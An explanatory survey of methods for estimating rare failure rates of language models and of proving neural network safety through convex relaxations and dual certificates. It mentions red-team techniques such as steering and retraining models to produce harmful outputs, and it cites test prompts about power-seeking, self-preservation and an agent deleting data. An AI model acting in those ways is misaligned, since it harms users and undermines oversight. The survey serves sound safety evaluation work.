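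In their main test of misuse, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and ran them on Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence rather than harmful answers in general. Their method also did well on 100,000 system prompts that might lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 0.05 in the predicted probability.

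Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, identify two conditions for such forecasts to be right. The tail has to be close to a straight line, which rules out even the normal distribution in finite samples, and the test set has to reach far enough into the tail to show the line. They also note that the worst of n prompts exceeds the one-in-n level 63% of the time, so even a perfect forecast of that level would usually underestimate the worst prompt's score. The method's forecasts typically avoid this because fitting a line to the top few scores biases them upward.

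The bias doesn't help if the test set misses a whole cluster of bad prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a cluster on which the model nearly always fails. A test of 1,000 prompts misses the cluster 90% of the time, and the fitted line then describes only the milder prompts. A deployment of 100,000 prompts will include about ten from the cluster.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model so that its failures become easier to forecast. They tried this on a language model told to keep a password secret and on an agent crossing a grid with hazards, each with a rare cluster of hard cases. Their first version often made the models predictable by making them fail more, so they blocked any update that would raise a task's risk. Forecast errors then fell substantially, and the models were about as safe as ones trained directly to avoid the failures. Because they built the clusters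 into the experiments, the results don't show that the training would help with a kind of failure nobody had anticipated.

### Wu and Hilton's experiment

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared estimation methods in a setting where the true probabilities were known. It used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random input, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code, English words, Spanish words and text in capitals. Each input token was drawn independently. The model always output its highest-scoring next token, so all the randomness was in the inputs. A "failure" meant that the model output a particular target token.

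Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution to find the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per case with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. Ordinary sampling with that many runs would usually produce no failures.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) works out how much each possible token at each position raises the target's score on average, and makes the tokens that raise it more likely to be sampled. It treats positions separately, so it misses cases where two tokens matter only in combination. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. Its steps are adapted from an algorithm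 for finding jailbreaks.

The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values or output scores and estimates the rare event's probability from the tail. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) models the gap between the highest score and the target's score as normally distributed. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes the network's internal values just before the output step and splits each sample into two uncorrelated parts. It combines every first part with every second part, so n real samples yield n² synthetic ones. With 2¹⁶ runs, that gives about 4.3 billion synthetic samples, enough to observe events with a probability of 10⁻⁹. This gain requires the two parts to be independent and to contribute about equally to the event. If the event depends on only one part, QLD does no better than ordinary sampling. If the parts tend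 to be extreme together, mixing them breaks up the combinations that cause failures, and the estimate can be much too low.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q̂ by the loss q/q̂ − ln(q/q̂) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. It penalises underestimates more heavily, so an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. "Constant" means giving the same best-fitting estimate for every token, which is about the best that ordinary sampling could do.

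| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat GLD, and GLD barely beat the constant. ITGIS was best on the smallest model and MHIS on the other two, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. These results are averages, and the scores varied a lot by type of prompt. On the four-layer model, MHIS scored 0.55 and ITGIS 2.30 on prompts that spelled out an acrostic, but MHIS scored 2.19 and ITGIS 1.66 on Spanish text.

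Despite this ranking, Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling is at least as hard as finding a failing input. Its estimate is zero unless at least one sampled input fails. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function with 256-bit outputs. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Importance sampling could miss a well-hidden trigger in a model for the same reason. An estimate based on the network's internals might still detect the trigger, but only if its assumptions hold in the unusual cases that matter.

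The experiment also differs greatly from real failures. A developer worried about one token could block it, and dangerous behaviour usually takes many tokens or actions. Real prompts don't consist of independently drawn tokens.

### How the scoring changes the ranking

The loss in Wu and Hilton's comparison is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that testers in practice won't have those probabilities. They propose a family of losses that stay finite at zero, with an adjustable parameter α. At α = 1.5 the losses penalise overestimates and underestimates about equally, and at higher values they penalise underestimates more. The losses are "proper", meaning that an estimator minimises its expected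 loss by reporting its best estimate.

A new method applies splitting to the network's internal values instead of its inputs. It doesn't need to find a failing input, but it has to assume a distribution for the internal values, and some of the values it reaches may not correspond to any real text. It was tested on the same models and distributions, without the fitted adjustment. At α = 1.5, it beat QLD and both importance sampling methods on the one-layer and four-layer models, and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. The importance sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens, a problem the fitted adjustment had partly hidden.

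The best method therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system may prefer QLD's bias toward overestimation, but a method that overestimates on these small models could underestimate on another. The reference values for the rarest cases are also uncertain. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 2³² runs, so its measured probability has a relative standard error of about 48%.

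### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Angell and colleagues estimate π(x) for one prompt at a time. They first showed that testing a single answer per prompt can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

Their proposal is an unsafe version of the same model. To make it, they take the average difference between the model's internal values on harmful and harmless text, and add a multiple of it to those values as the model writes. The weight of an answer is a product with one factor per token, so small differences between the two models compound quickly over a long answer. To limit this, they can mix the unsafe model with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens, which makes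 every later factor 1. On five open models, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴.

Another model then reworded each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, rewording changed the estimated failure rate from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The lower figure is far too small to check with 10,000 samples, but the general pattern held in samples from the riskiest rewrites. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate of another prompt with the same meaning. Estimates for 30% of the rewrites did predict the worst case among the other 70% well, though this was a fairly easy test because both groups came from the same 309 requests.

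This kind of steering needs examples of the failure, which may be hard to get if the failure is very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by retraining a copy of the model to fail more often, a method they call iterative unalignment. The training rewards a stand-in for the failure that gives partial credit, and a penalty keeps the copy close to the original so that it doesn't fail in only a few ways. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting data, the stand-in might reward any delete command. The stand-in can safely be broader than the failure, since C discards false alarms. If it is narrower, the copy never learns some of the ways to fail, and the estimate is too low for the same reason as in the example with kinds A and B.

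They tested the method on 319 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 Small (120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in up to 50 tokens of text. Estimates for these events could be checked precisely because the model gives the token's probability at each step, even in runs where the token never appears. For the 60 GPT-2 events of this kind with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 128 samples after training were typically enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of 15 of the true value. With training included, the median efficiency gain over ordinary sampling was 5,670-fold for events this rare on the two models.

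The savings in compute were much smaller when the event was three tokens appearing in any order. Estimating the probability of the rarest such event, about four in a million, took 11 times less compute than ordinary sampling, but estimating that of the most common, 0.7%, took about 146 times more because of the training. Harmful actions by an agent are more like these combined events than like single tokens, and there is no comparable way to check estimates of their probability.

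### Which estimates come with confidence bounds

These figures are all estimates for a specific input distribution or a single prompt, and they are as vulnerable to distribution shift as ordinary test results.

The forecasts from worst cases have no confidence bounds, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They tested forecasts up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set and did not test changes in the kind of prompt. Activation extrapolation also lacks confidence bounds, and Parulekar and Liu describe their method's results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

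Importance sampling provides a valid lower bound on the failure rate, which can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that can't be negative exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is at least a twentieth of the estimate. Wang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for splitting, assuming that no round's estimate is too high on average. It limits how far the estimate can rise above the true value, even if testers choose when to stop after seeing the data, but not how far it can fall below.

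An upper limit on the failure rate requires a cap W on the weight p(x)/g(x) that holds for every failing input, including those nobody has found. Failures with total probability β under D then have probability at least β/W under the proposal, so N draws from the proposal without a failure give a limit of about 3W/N, compared with about 3/N for ordinary tests. Testers can guarantee W = 2 by drawing half their inputs from D, but the limit is then about 6/N, twice that of ordinary tests. Improving on ordinary tests requires W below 1, which means that the proposal makes every failing input likelier than D does. Testers can know this only if they already know where failures can't occur, for instance from a proof that covers part of the input space.

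## How a convex relaxation proves that no input fails

For neural networks, a relaxation turns a claim about infinitely many inputs into a single bound that a computer can calculate.

Suppose the failure check C returns 1 if a number, the failure score, is at least a threshold t. For a network that controls a pump, the score might be the pressure and t the pressure at which a pipe bursts.

Consider a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU units, or neurons. Both neurons receive x and output ReLU(x) = max(0, x), and the network subtracts one output from the other:

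h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The result is always 0, so if h is the failure score, the network is safe at thresholds of both 0.75 and 0.25. This is clear from the formula, but a tool that treats the neurons separately can fail to prove it.

### The soundness argument

Each input x produces one list of values v, containing the input, the output of every neuron and the final output. Let R be the set of lists that inputs in X produce. For the tiny network, v = (x, z₁, z₂) is enough, where z₁ and z₂ are the two neurons' outputs. R contains (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) but not (0, 0.5, 0), because both neurons output 0 when x is 0. A relaxation replaces R with a larger set R′ that is easier to optimise over. It may also replace the failure score F with a simpler score F′.

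Suppose that R′ contains all of R, that F′(v) ≥ F(v) for every v in R, and that F′(v) ≤ B for every v in R′. If B is below t, no input in X fails. To prove this, take any x in X and let v be the list it produces. Then v is in R and therefore in R′, so

F(v) ≤ F′(v) ≤ B < t,

and C returns 0. The argument works for any x in X, so it covers all of them.

If B is t or more, we can't conclude whether any input fails, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Fast and Complete*. A real input may fail, the high score may belong to a list that no input produces, or B may be higher than any score in R′. The result should therefore be reported as "unknown" rather than "unsafe".

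### Four conditions for a useful certificate

The relaxed set has to contain every value the network can actually produce. Zhao proves this for ReLU networks one layer at a time. If the relaxed set contains all the real values up to some layer, then applying the next layer's weights and a relaxed ReLU that includes the exact one gives a set that contains all the real values through that next layer. Containment can fail if a tool estimates a neuron's range from samples. If 1,000 sampled inputs to the tiny network all fall between −0.9 and 0.9, a tool that uses this range will cap each neuron at 0.9 and leave out its real output of 1 at x = 1.

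The relaxed score must never be lower than the true one. Suppose a classifier fails if either of two wrong labels outscores the right one, and their leads over it are −1 and 0.2. Using the average lead, −0.4, as the score would make the input look safe even though the second wrong label wins. The score is often a weighted sum of the network's outputs, which needs no relaxing. If C is a neural network, its neurons need relaxing too, and any error this introduces must raise the score.

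The bound must be proved, and a failed search doesn't prove one. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), a standard attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no small change that made a digit classifier misread an image of an 8. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the classifier read it as a 2. Searching the relaxed set has the same weakness, because each list a search finds shows only that the relaxed maximum is at least as high as the value for that list.

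Finally, there has to be enough slack for a useful system to pass. A safe network gets a certificate only if its true worst score plus the relaxation gap is below t. If the gap were so large that only networks that ignore their inputs could pass, the method would be sound but useless. (Developers can also train networks to leave more slack.)

### From one image to an optimisation problem

Kolter and Wong (2017) made early and influential use of this argument in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. They wanted to prove that no small change to an image could alter the label a classifier gives it.

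Take an image x₀ that the classifier reads as an 8, and let X be every image in which each pixel differs from x₀ by at most ε. The classifier's last layer gives each digit a number, and the highest number decides the label. To rule out a change from 8 to 2, let the failure score be

F = f₂(x) − f₈(x),

with a threshold of 0. If the largest value of F over X is negative, no permitted change makes the classifier prefer 2 to 8. With ten digits there are nine rival labels, and proving all nine bounds certifies the image.

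Combining this subtraction with the last layer's weights before computing bounds, as Gowal and colleagues do, can give a tighter bound on F. Suppose f₈ = z + 0.5 and f₂ = z, where z lies between 0 and 1. Bounding the two separately gives f₂ ≤ 1 and f₈ ≥ 0.5, which only shows that F ≤ 0.5. Subtracting first cancels z and gives F = −0.5 exactly.

The adversarial polytope is Kolter and Wong's name for the set of final-layer values that images in X can produce. It has flat sides but usually isn't convex, which means that some straight lines between its points pass outside it. Kolter and Wong enclose it in a larger convex set, the convex outer polytope. This makes optimisation much easier, because any local maximum of a linear score on a convex set is also the global maximum. An exact description of the adversarial polytope would need a yes-or-no variable for every hidden neuron, and a large network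 can have millions.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, had already used this relaxation of each ReLU to speed up an exact search. Kolter and Wong instead trained a network to satisfy the outer bound itself. In their first version, a digit classifier had a provable error rate below 8.4% on test images when each pixel could change by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure averages worst-case certificates for individual images over a test set.

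The check can also run on images that arrive in use, even if nobody knows their true labels. Suppose an attacker changes each pixel of a correctly classified image by at most ε, so the original is within ε of the image that arrives. If the classifier provably gives the same label to everything within ε of the arriving image, it gives the original that label too, and the attack has failed. If the check cannot prove this, it flags the image, which may be harmless. Kolter and Wong expected it to flag most inputs to a normally trained network.

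### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation tracks the lowest and highest values each neuron might have. Gowal and colleagues describe a range by its midpoint μ and radius r. A layer that computes Wx + b turns these into Wμ + b and |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute value of each entry of W. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range.

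In the tiny network, both neurons receive values in [−1, 1] and output values in [0, 1]. The final subtraction has weights 1 and −1, so the midpoint is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the radius is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. This gives an upper bound of 1 on h, which certifies neither threshold. No input reaches that bound, because h = 1 would require z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0 at the same time, but z₁ is 1 only when x is 1, and z₂ is 0 only when x is 0 or less. The interval bound is loose because it doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same x. It takes little compute, about as much as running the network twice.

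### The triangle relaxation and linear programming

The triangle relaxation keeps the connection between a neuron's input s and its output z. It starts from proved bounds l ≤ s ≤ u. If l is at least 0, then z = s, and if u is at most 0, then z = 0. Either way the neuron is stable, in the terminology of *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), and needs no relaxation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and three inequalities replace z = max(0, s):

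z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

The last inequality keeps z on or below the straight line that joins ReLU's values at l and u. ReLU is convex, so it never rises above that line between l and u, and every pair (s, z) it can produce there satisfies all three inequalities. The inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u).

With l = −1 and u = 1, the top edge is z ≤ (x + 1)/2. Using the top edge for z₁ and the two lower edges for z₂ gives

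h = z₁ − z₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x).

The right-hand side rises until x = 0, where it equals 1/2, and then falls. The bound of 1/2 proves that no input scores above 0.75, but it does not settle whether any input scores above 0.25. The relaxed maximum is at (0, 1/2, 0), a list of values that no input produces. Running the real network at x = 0 gives 0, so that input does not exceed the 0.25 threshold.

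Maximising a linear score subject to linear inequalities is called linear programming, and standard solvers can do it. In a deeper network, a tool needs l and u for each neuron before it can write down that neuron's triangle. Ehlers gets rough ranges from intervals, then narrows them by solving two linear programs per neuron, one for its lowest value and one for its highest. Narrower ranges give smaller triangles, and the process can be repeated.

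Ehlers also adds the specification to the constraints, which for a safety proof means assuming that the network fails and looking for a contradiction. On the tiny network, this can even prove that h stays below 0.25. If h is at least 0.25, the triangles allow only values of x between −0.5 and 0.5. Rebuilding them on that range lowers the top edge to (x + 0.5)/2, which allows h to reach 0.25 only at x = 0. But both neurons output 0 there, so h is 0, which contradicts the assumption. On a larger network, each round requires solving many linear programs, and the ranges may stop shrinking before any contradiction appears.

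### Linear bound propagation

A linear program for a whole network has a variable for every hidden neuron, and Kolter and Wong thought standard solvers could solve it only for very small networks. Linear bound propagation doesn't need a solver. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes it as the basis of state-of-the-art neural network verification.

The method keeps the triangle's top edge but replaces the two lower edges with a single line, z ≥ αs, where α is any number from 0 to 1. It then works backwards from the output:

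1. Write the score as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each output that has a negative weight with its lower line. This can only raise the sum.
3. Each line depends on the neuron's input, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Substitute that sum, collect the terms, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
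4. Maximise the resulting linear function over X. If every input can vary by ε around a central value, the maximum is the function's value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

In the tiny network, z₁ has weight 1 and z₂ has weight −1, so

h ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = 1/2 + (1/2 − α)x ≤ 1/2 + |1/2 − α|.

At α = 1/2 the terms in x cancel, and the bound is 1/2, the same as with the full triangle. At α = 0 or α = 1 the bound is 1, no better than with intervals. Interval arithmetic cannot use this cancellation because it reduces each neuron to a lower and an upper bound before the subtraction.

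| Method | Upper bound on h | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | unknown | unknown |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | 1 | unknown | unknown |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.3 | 0.7 | certified | unknown |
| Linear bounds, α = 1/2 | 1/2 | certified | unknown |
| Triangle relaxation, one round | 1/2 | certified | unknown |

Choosing α well is hard. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which picks the lower line that leaves the smallest area between itself and ReLU. This means α = 1 if u ≥ |l|, and α = 0 otherwise. On the tiny network, CROWN sets α = 1 and gives the useless bound of 1. An older method, Fast-Lin, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, which gives α = 1/2 and a bound of 1/2.

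The order was reversed in tests on two large image classifiers, where CROWN certified changes that were on average 19% to 26% larger than those Fast-Lin certified. CROWN could also handle a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Choosing the slope that keeps the relaxation's area small is a reasonable rule of thumb for a single neuron, but the best slope depends on how the neurons combine. Xu and colleagues therefore use gradient methods to adjust the slopes for each problem.

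### Certificates from unfinished optimisation

Certifying the threshold of 0.75 does not require the best α. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so an optimiser that stops early at α = 0.3 still proves that h is at most 0.7. But an unfinished search for the highest relaxed score does not prove an upper bound. If the search has only reached (−0.6, 0.2, 0), its score is 0.2, which is below 0.25, but the relaxed maximum is 0.5.

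The difference is an instance of linear programming duality. The original problem looks for the highest score that the inequalities allow. Its dual looks for the lowest upper bound that follows from adding the inequalities together. A feasible dual solution gives each inequality a multiplier of zero or more, chosen so that the left-hand sides add up to the score. For α = 0.3, the multipliers are:

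| Multiplier | Inequality |
|---|---|
| 1 | z₁ − x/2 ≤ 1/2 |
| 0.3 | x − z₂ ≤ 0 |
| 0.7 | −z₂ ≤ 0 |
| 0.2 | x ≤ 1 |

The terms in x cancel, and the sum is z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0.7. These four numbers cover every x from −1 to 1.

In general, write the inequalities as Av ≤ b and the score as gᵀv. If every entry of λ is at least zero and λᵀA = gᵀ, then

gᵀv = λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* calls such a λ a "dual bound certificate". To check one, a program confirms that the multipliers aren't negative, does the multiplication and compares λᵀb with the threshold.

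*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* proves that suitable multipliers exist for every linear bound that holds on a non-empty set defined by linear inequalities, so requiring a certificate of this kind excludes none of these bounds. If the numbers in the problem are fractions, the multipliers can be fractions too, so the checker can use exact arithmetic. For the bound of 1/2 on the tiny network, the multipliers are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

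The multipliers prove only that the bound follows from the inequalities. The checker must also confirm that the inequalities hold for the network. For example, z₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 depends on the definition of ReLU and on the neuron's input range being [−1, 1]. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that bounds derived through a neuron's behaviour generally need a separate proof rule. In a deep network, each neuron's range needs its own proof, going back to the inputs. Even then, the certificate covers only the network in exact arithmetic, a limitation that Szász and colleagues exploited.

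Kolter and Wong found that they could compute the dual with a second network, whose calculation closely resembles the backpropagation used to train the original. The slopes α are the second network's adjustable settings. Every permitted choice of slopes gives a guaranteed bound, though gradient methods may not find the best one. To find the neurons' ranges with less computation, they skip the optimisation and set α = u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's top edge.

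Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that Fast-Lin and CROWN both perform this dual calculation with particular slopes. If the neurons' ranges are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. But the slopes also affect the ranges in earlier layers, and Xu and colleagues found that optimising the slopes and ranges together can give a tighter bound than a linear program with those ranges fixed.

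### Where the looseness comes from

Intervals and triangles both give the correct range, [0, 1], for each individual neuron in the tiny network. The error appears only when the network combines the two neurons' outputs.

The triangle relaxation uses the same x for both neurons, so its bound is 1/2 rather than 1. But it does not enforce that x determines both outputs. At x = 0, each triangle allows any output from 0 to 1/2, so the optimiser can set z₁ to 1/2 and z₂ to 0, although the real neurons always give equal outputs. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, identify this as a general feature of single-neuron relaxations, which process each ReLU separately without representing how the neurons depend on one another.

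Adding the constraint z₁ = z₂ would lower the bound to 0, which certifies both thresholds. The constraint is sound because every real list satisfies it. Useful joint constraints are rarely this easy to find in a large network. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, derive them for only a few selected neurons to save time. Other methods use semidefinite relaxations or split the problem into cases.

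The triangle relaxation's error here comes from enclosing each neuron separately, not from convexity. The smallest convex set that contains R has z₁ = z₂ everywhere, so it gives the exact maximum of 0. The smallest convex set gives the exact maximum for any linear score, but finding its inequalities can be as hard as solving the original problem.

The bound also depends on how a network computes its output. A network with a single neuron could compute the constant function 0 as 0 × ReLU(x), and even interval bounds would then give exactly 0. Another network with the same output on every input can get a looser bound, so the same tool can verify one network and fail to verify the other.

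## How tight a relaxation can be and what exact proof costs

The triangle relaxation proves only that h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is at most 1/2, although h is always 0. Rewriting the network as 0 × ReLU(x) makes the bound exact, but rewriting doesn't always work. As Mao and colleagues recount, Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that the triangle relaxation gives inexact bounds for every ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. An exact answer then requires a tighter relaxation or a search through separate cases, and both take more computing time.

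### The single-neuron barrier

By 2019 researchers had published many fast relaxations. Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of them, however well optimised, cannot give tighter bounds than the best convex relaxation of each neuron taken separately, which for ReLU is the triangle. Even the Lagrangian dual of the original, unrelaxed problem gives the same bound as this relaxation for ReLU and most other common activation functions.

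They then measured how much the limit matters in practice. For each network, they solved the triangle relaxation exactly, using linear programs to find the lowest and highest value of every hidden neuron. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for three digit classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they are or after some permitted change. A failing input proves that an image counts towards this share, while a certificate proves that it doesn't.

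| Training and permitted change per pixel | Robust error is at least | At most, by exact search | At most, by the best triangle bounds | At most, by Kolter and Wong's fast dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacks, 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On the relaxed bound itself, 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

Fully optimising the relaxation lowered the upper bound for the second network from 71.3% to 61.6%, but the true figure is at most 34.4%. At least 27% of the test images were therefore safe, but the triangle relaxation could not prove it. The exact search reached its one-hour limit on many images, so the true figure for the first two networks is still uncertain. For the third network, the search finished and showed that the triangle bounds were nearly right.

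In another test, they looked for the largest change that leaves an image's label intact, using ten images from each of two datasets. For digit classifiers with ordinary or attack-based training, the largest change the relaxation could certify was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change that let an attack succeed. Part of that gap may come from the attack, since a stronger one might have succeeded with a smaller change.

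### Relaxing several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints that involve several neurons at once, such as z₁ = z₂ for the tiny network h.

The larger of two numbers needs a less obvious constraint. For x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1,

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + c, where c = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The triangle's top edge is c ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the output is at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. Since c is either 0 or x₁ − x₂, and neither can exceed 1 − x₂, we can add the constraint c ≤ 1 − x₂, which lowers the bound to exactly 1. The triangle can't include this constraint because it relates c only to the difference x₁ − x₂, not to x₂ itself. k-ReLU, an earlier multi-neuron method, would also omit it because it groups only unstable neurons and this network has just one.

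### The universal barrier

Mao and colleagues proved that a relaxation can be inexact even when it covers all the neurons in a layer at once. They considered the tightest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which encloses the input-output pairs of each whole layer in their smallest convex set.

Their counterexample has two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

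and the rest of the network computes

f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|,

with two ReLUs for each absolute value. Suppose that low outputs are dangerous and the network fails if f is 1/2 or less.

The true minimum of f is 1, reached at the input (−1, 0), where u₁ = u₂ = 0.5. If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so f = 2 − (u₁ + u₂) is at least 1. If either is 0, its term contributes 1, so f is again at least 1.

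The relaxation can't prove any lower bound above 0. The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where f is 0. No input produces (1, 1), but the later layers' constraints can't exclude it, because they relate u only to what comes after it and, to be sound, must allow every value of u in the set passed to them.

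The error can be as large as you like. Take one input x between −1 and 1, set u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x), and let

f = 2T(|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1/2|)

for any positive T. The true minimum is T, at x = 0. The ends of the input range give u = (0, 0) and u = (2, 1), whose midpoint (1, 1/2) makes f zero, so the relaxation is off by at least T. Mao and colleagues prove that such a network exists for every error T and every convex input region with flat sides that is larger than a single point. Multiplying the weights by a constant enlarges the error and the true minimum together, so absolute error alone could be a matter of units. They show, however, that the relative error can also be arbitrarily large.

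Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the barrier. A relaxation that takes the smallest convex set for the entire network is exact, but one that covers only a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, even 99%, still fails on some networks. Such a network can be built by splitting a failing network into two halves and joining them with many layers that only copy their input. With enough copying layers, no group of layers that the relaxation treats together reaches from one half to the other. The result also holds for common smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

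These theorems concern the worst network for each relaxation. They don't show that the networks people use have large errors, so measurements like those of Salman and colleagues are still needed.

Mao and colleagues give two ways to make the layer-by-layer relaxation exact. The first adds a few layers that clip the network's output to its true range, which leaves real outputs unchanged and removes impossible ones. This isn't useful for verification, because whoever adds the layers must already know the true range. But it proves that every continuous piecewise linear function has some ReLU network that this relaxation bounds exactly, which isn't true of the triangle relaxation. The second way, similar to what exact verifiers do, is to split the input region into convex pieces that each stay convex through every layer.

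### Zonotopes, star sets and semidefinite relaxations

Some tools describe the relaxed set as an affine image of a simpler set, meaning that they stretch, rotate and shift a simple shape. A zonotope is an affine image of a box. On the tiny network h, a zonotope method writes each neuron's output as

z = x/2 + 1/4 + e/4,

where e is an unknown error between −1 and 1. Both neurons share x but have their own errors e₁ and e₂, so h = (e₁ − e₂)/4 is at most 1/2. A star set also allows linear inequalities on the unknowns, so it can represent the triangle exactly, and finding its extreme values takes linear programming.

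Semidefinite relaxations instead keep track of products of pairs of variables. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang introduced one for ReLU networks in 2018. It starts from the fact that z = ReLU(s) holds exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0.

Suppose a vector contains the number 1 and all the network's values, and let P be the matrix of products of every pair of its entries. The constraints are linear in the entries of P. Any P built this way has rank one and is positive semidefinite, which means that wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w. The relaxation still requires P to be positive semidefinite but drops the rank-one requirement. In effect, the variables can now be random, and the constraints have to hold only on average.

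This does not improve on the triangle for h. Let x be −1 or 1 with equal probability, let z₁ be ReLU(x), and let z₂ always be 0. The constraint z₂ ≥ x fails when x = 1, but it holds on average because both averages are 0. The average of z₁ − z₂ is then 1/2, and no other choice gives a larger average. To see this, let m be the average of x. The constraint z₁(z₁ − x) = 0 makes the average of (z₁ − x/2)² at most 1/4, so z₁ averages at most m/2 + 1/2. The average of z₂ is at least max(0, m), which is at least m/2.

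A doubly non-negative relaxation also requires the product of any two non-negative quantities to have a non-negative average. Since z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ − x ≥ 0, the average of z₁(z₂ − x) can't be negative. In the random example it is −1/2, so this requirement excludes that example. In general, the average of z₁z₂ is at least the average of z₁x, which equals the average of z₁². By symmetry, it is also at least the average of z₂². The average of (z₁ − z₂)² is then at most 0, so z₁ and z₂ are equal and the bound on h is exactly 0.

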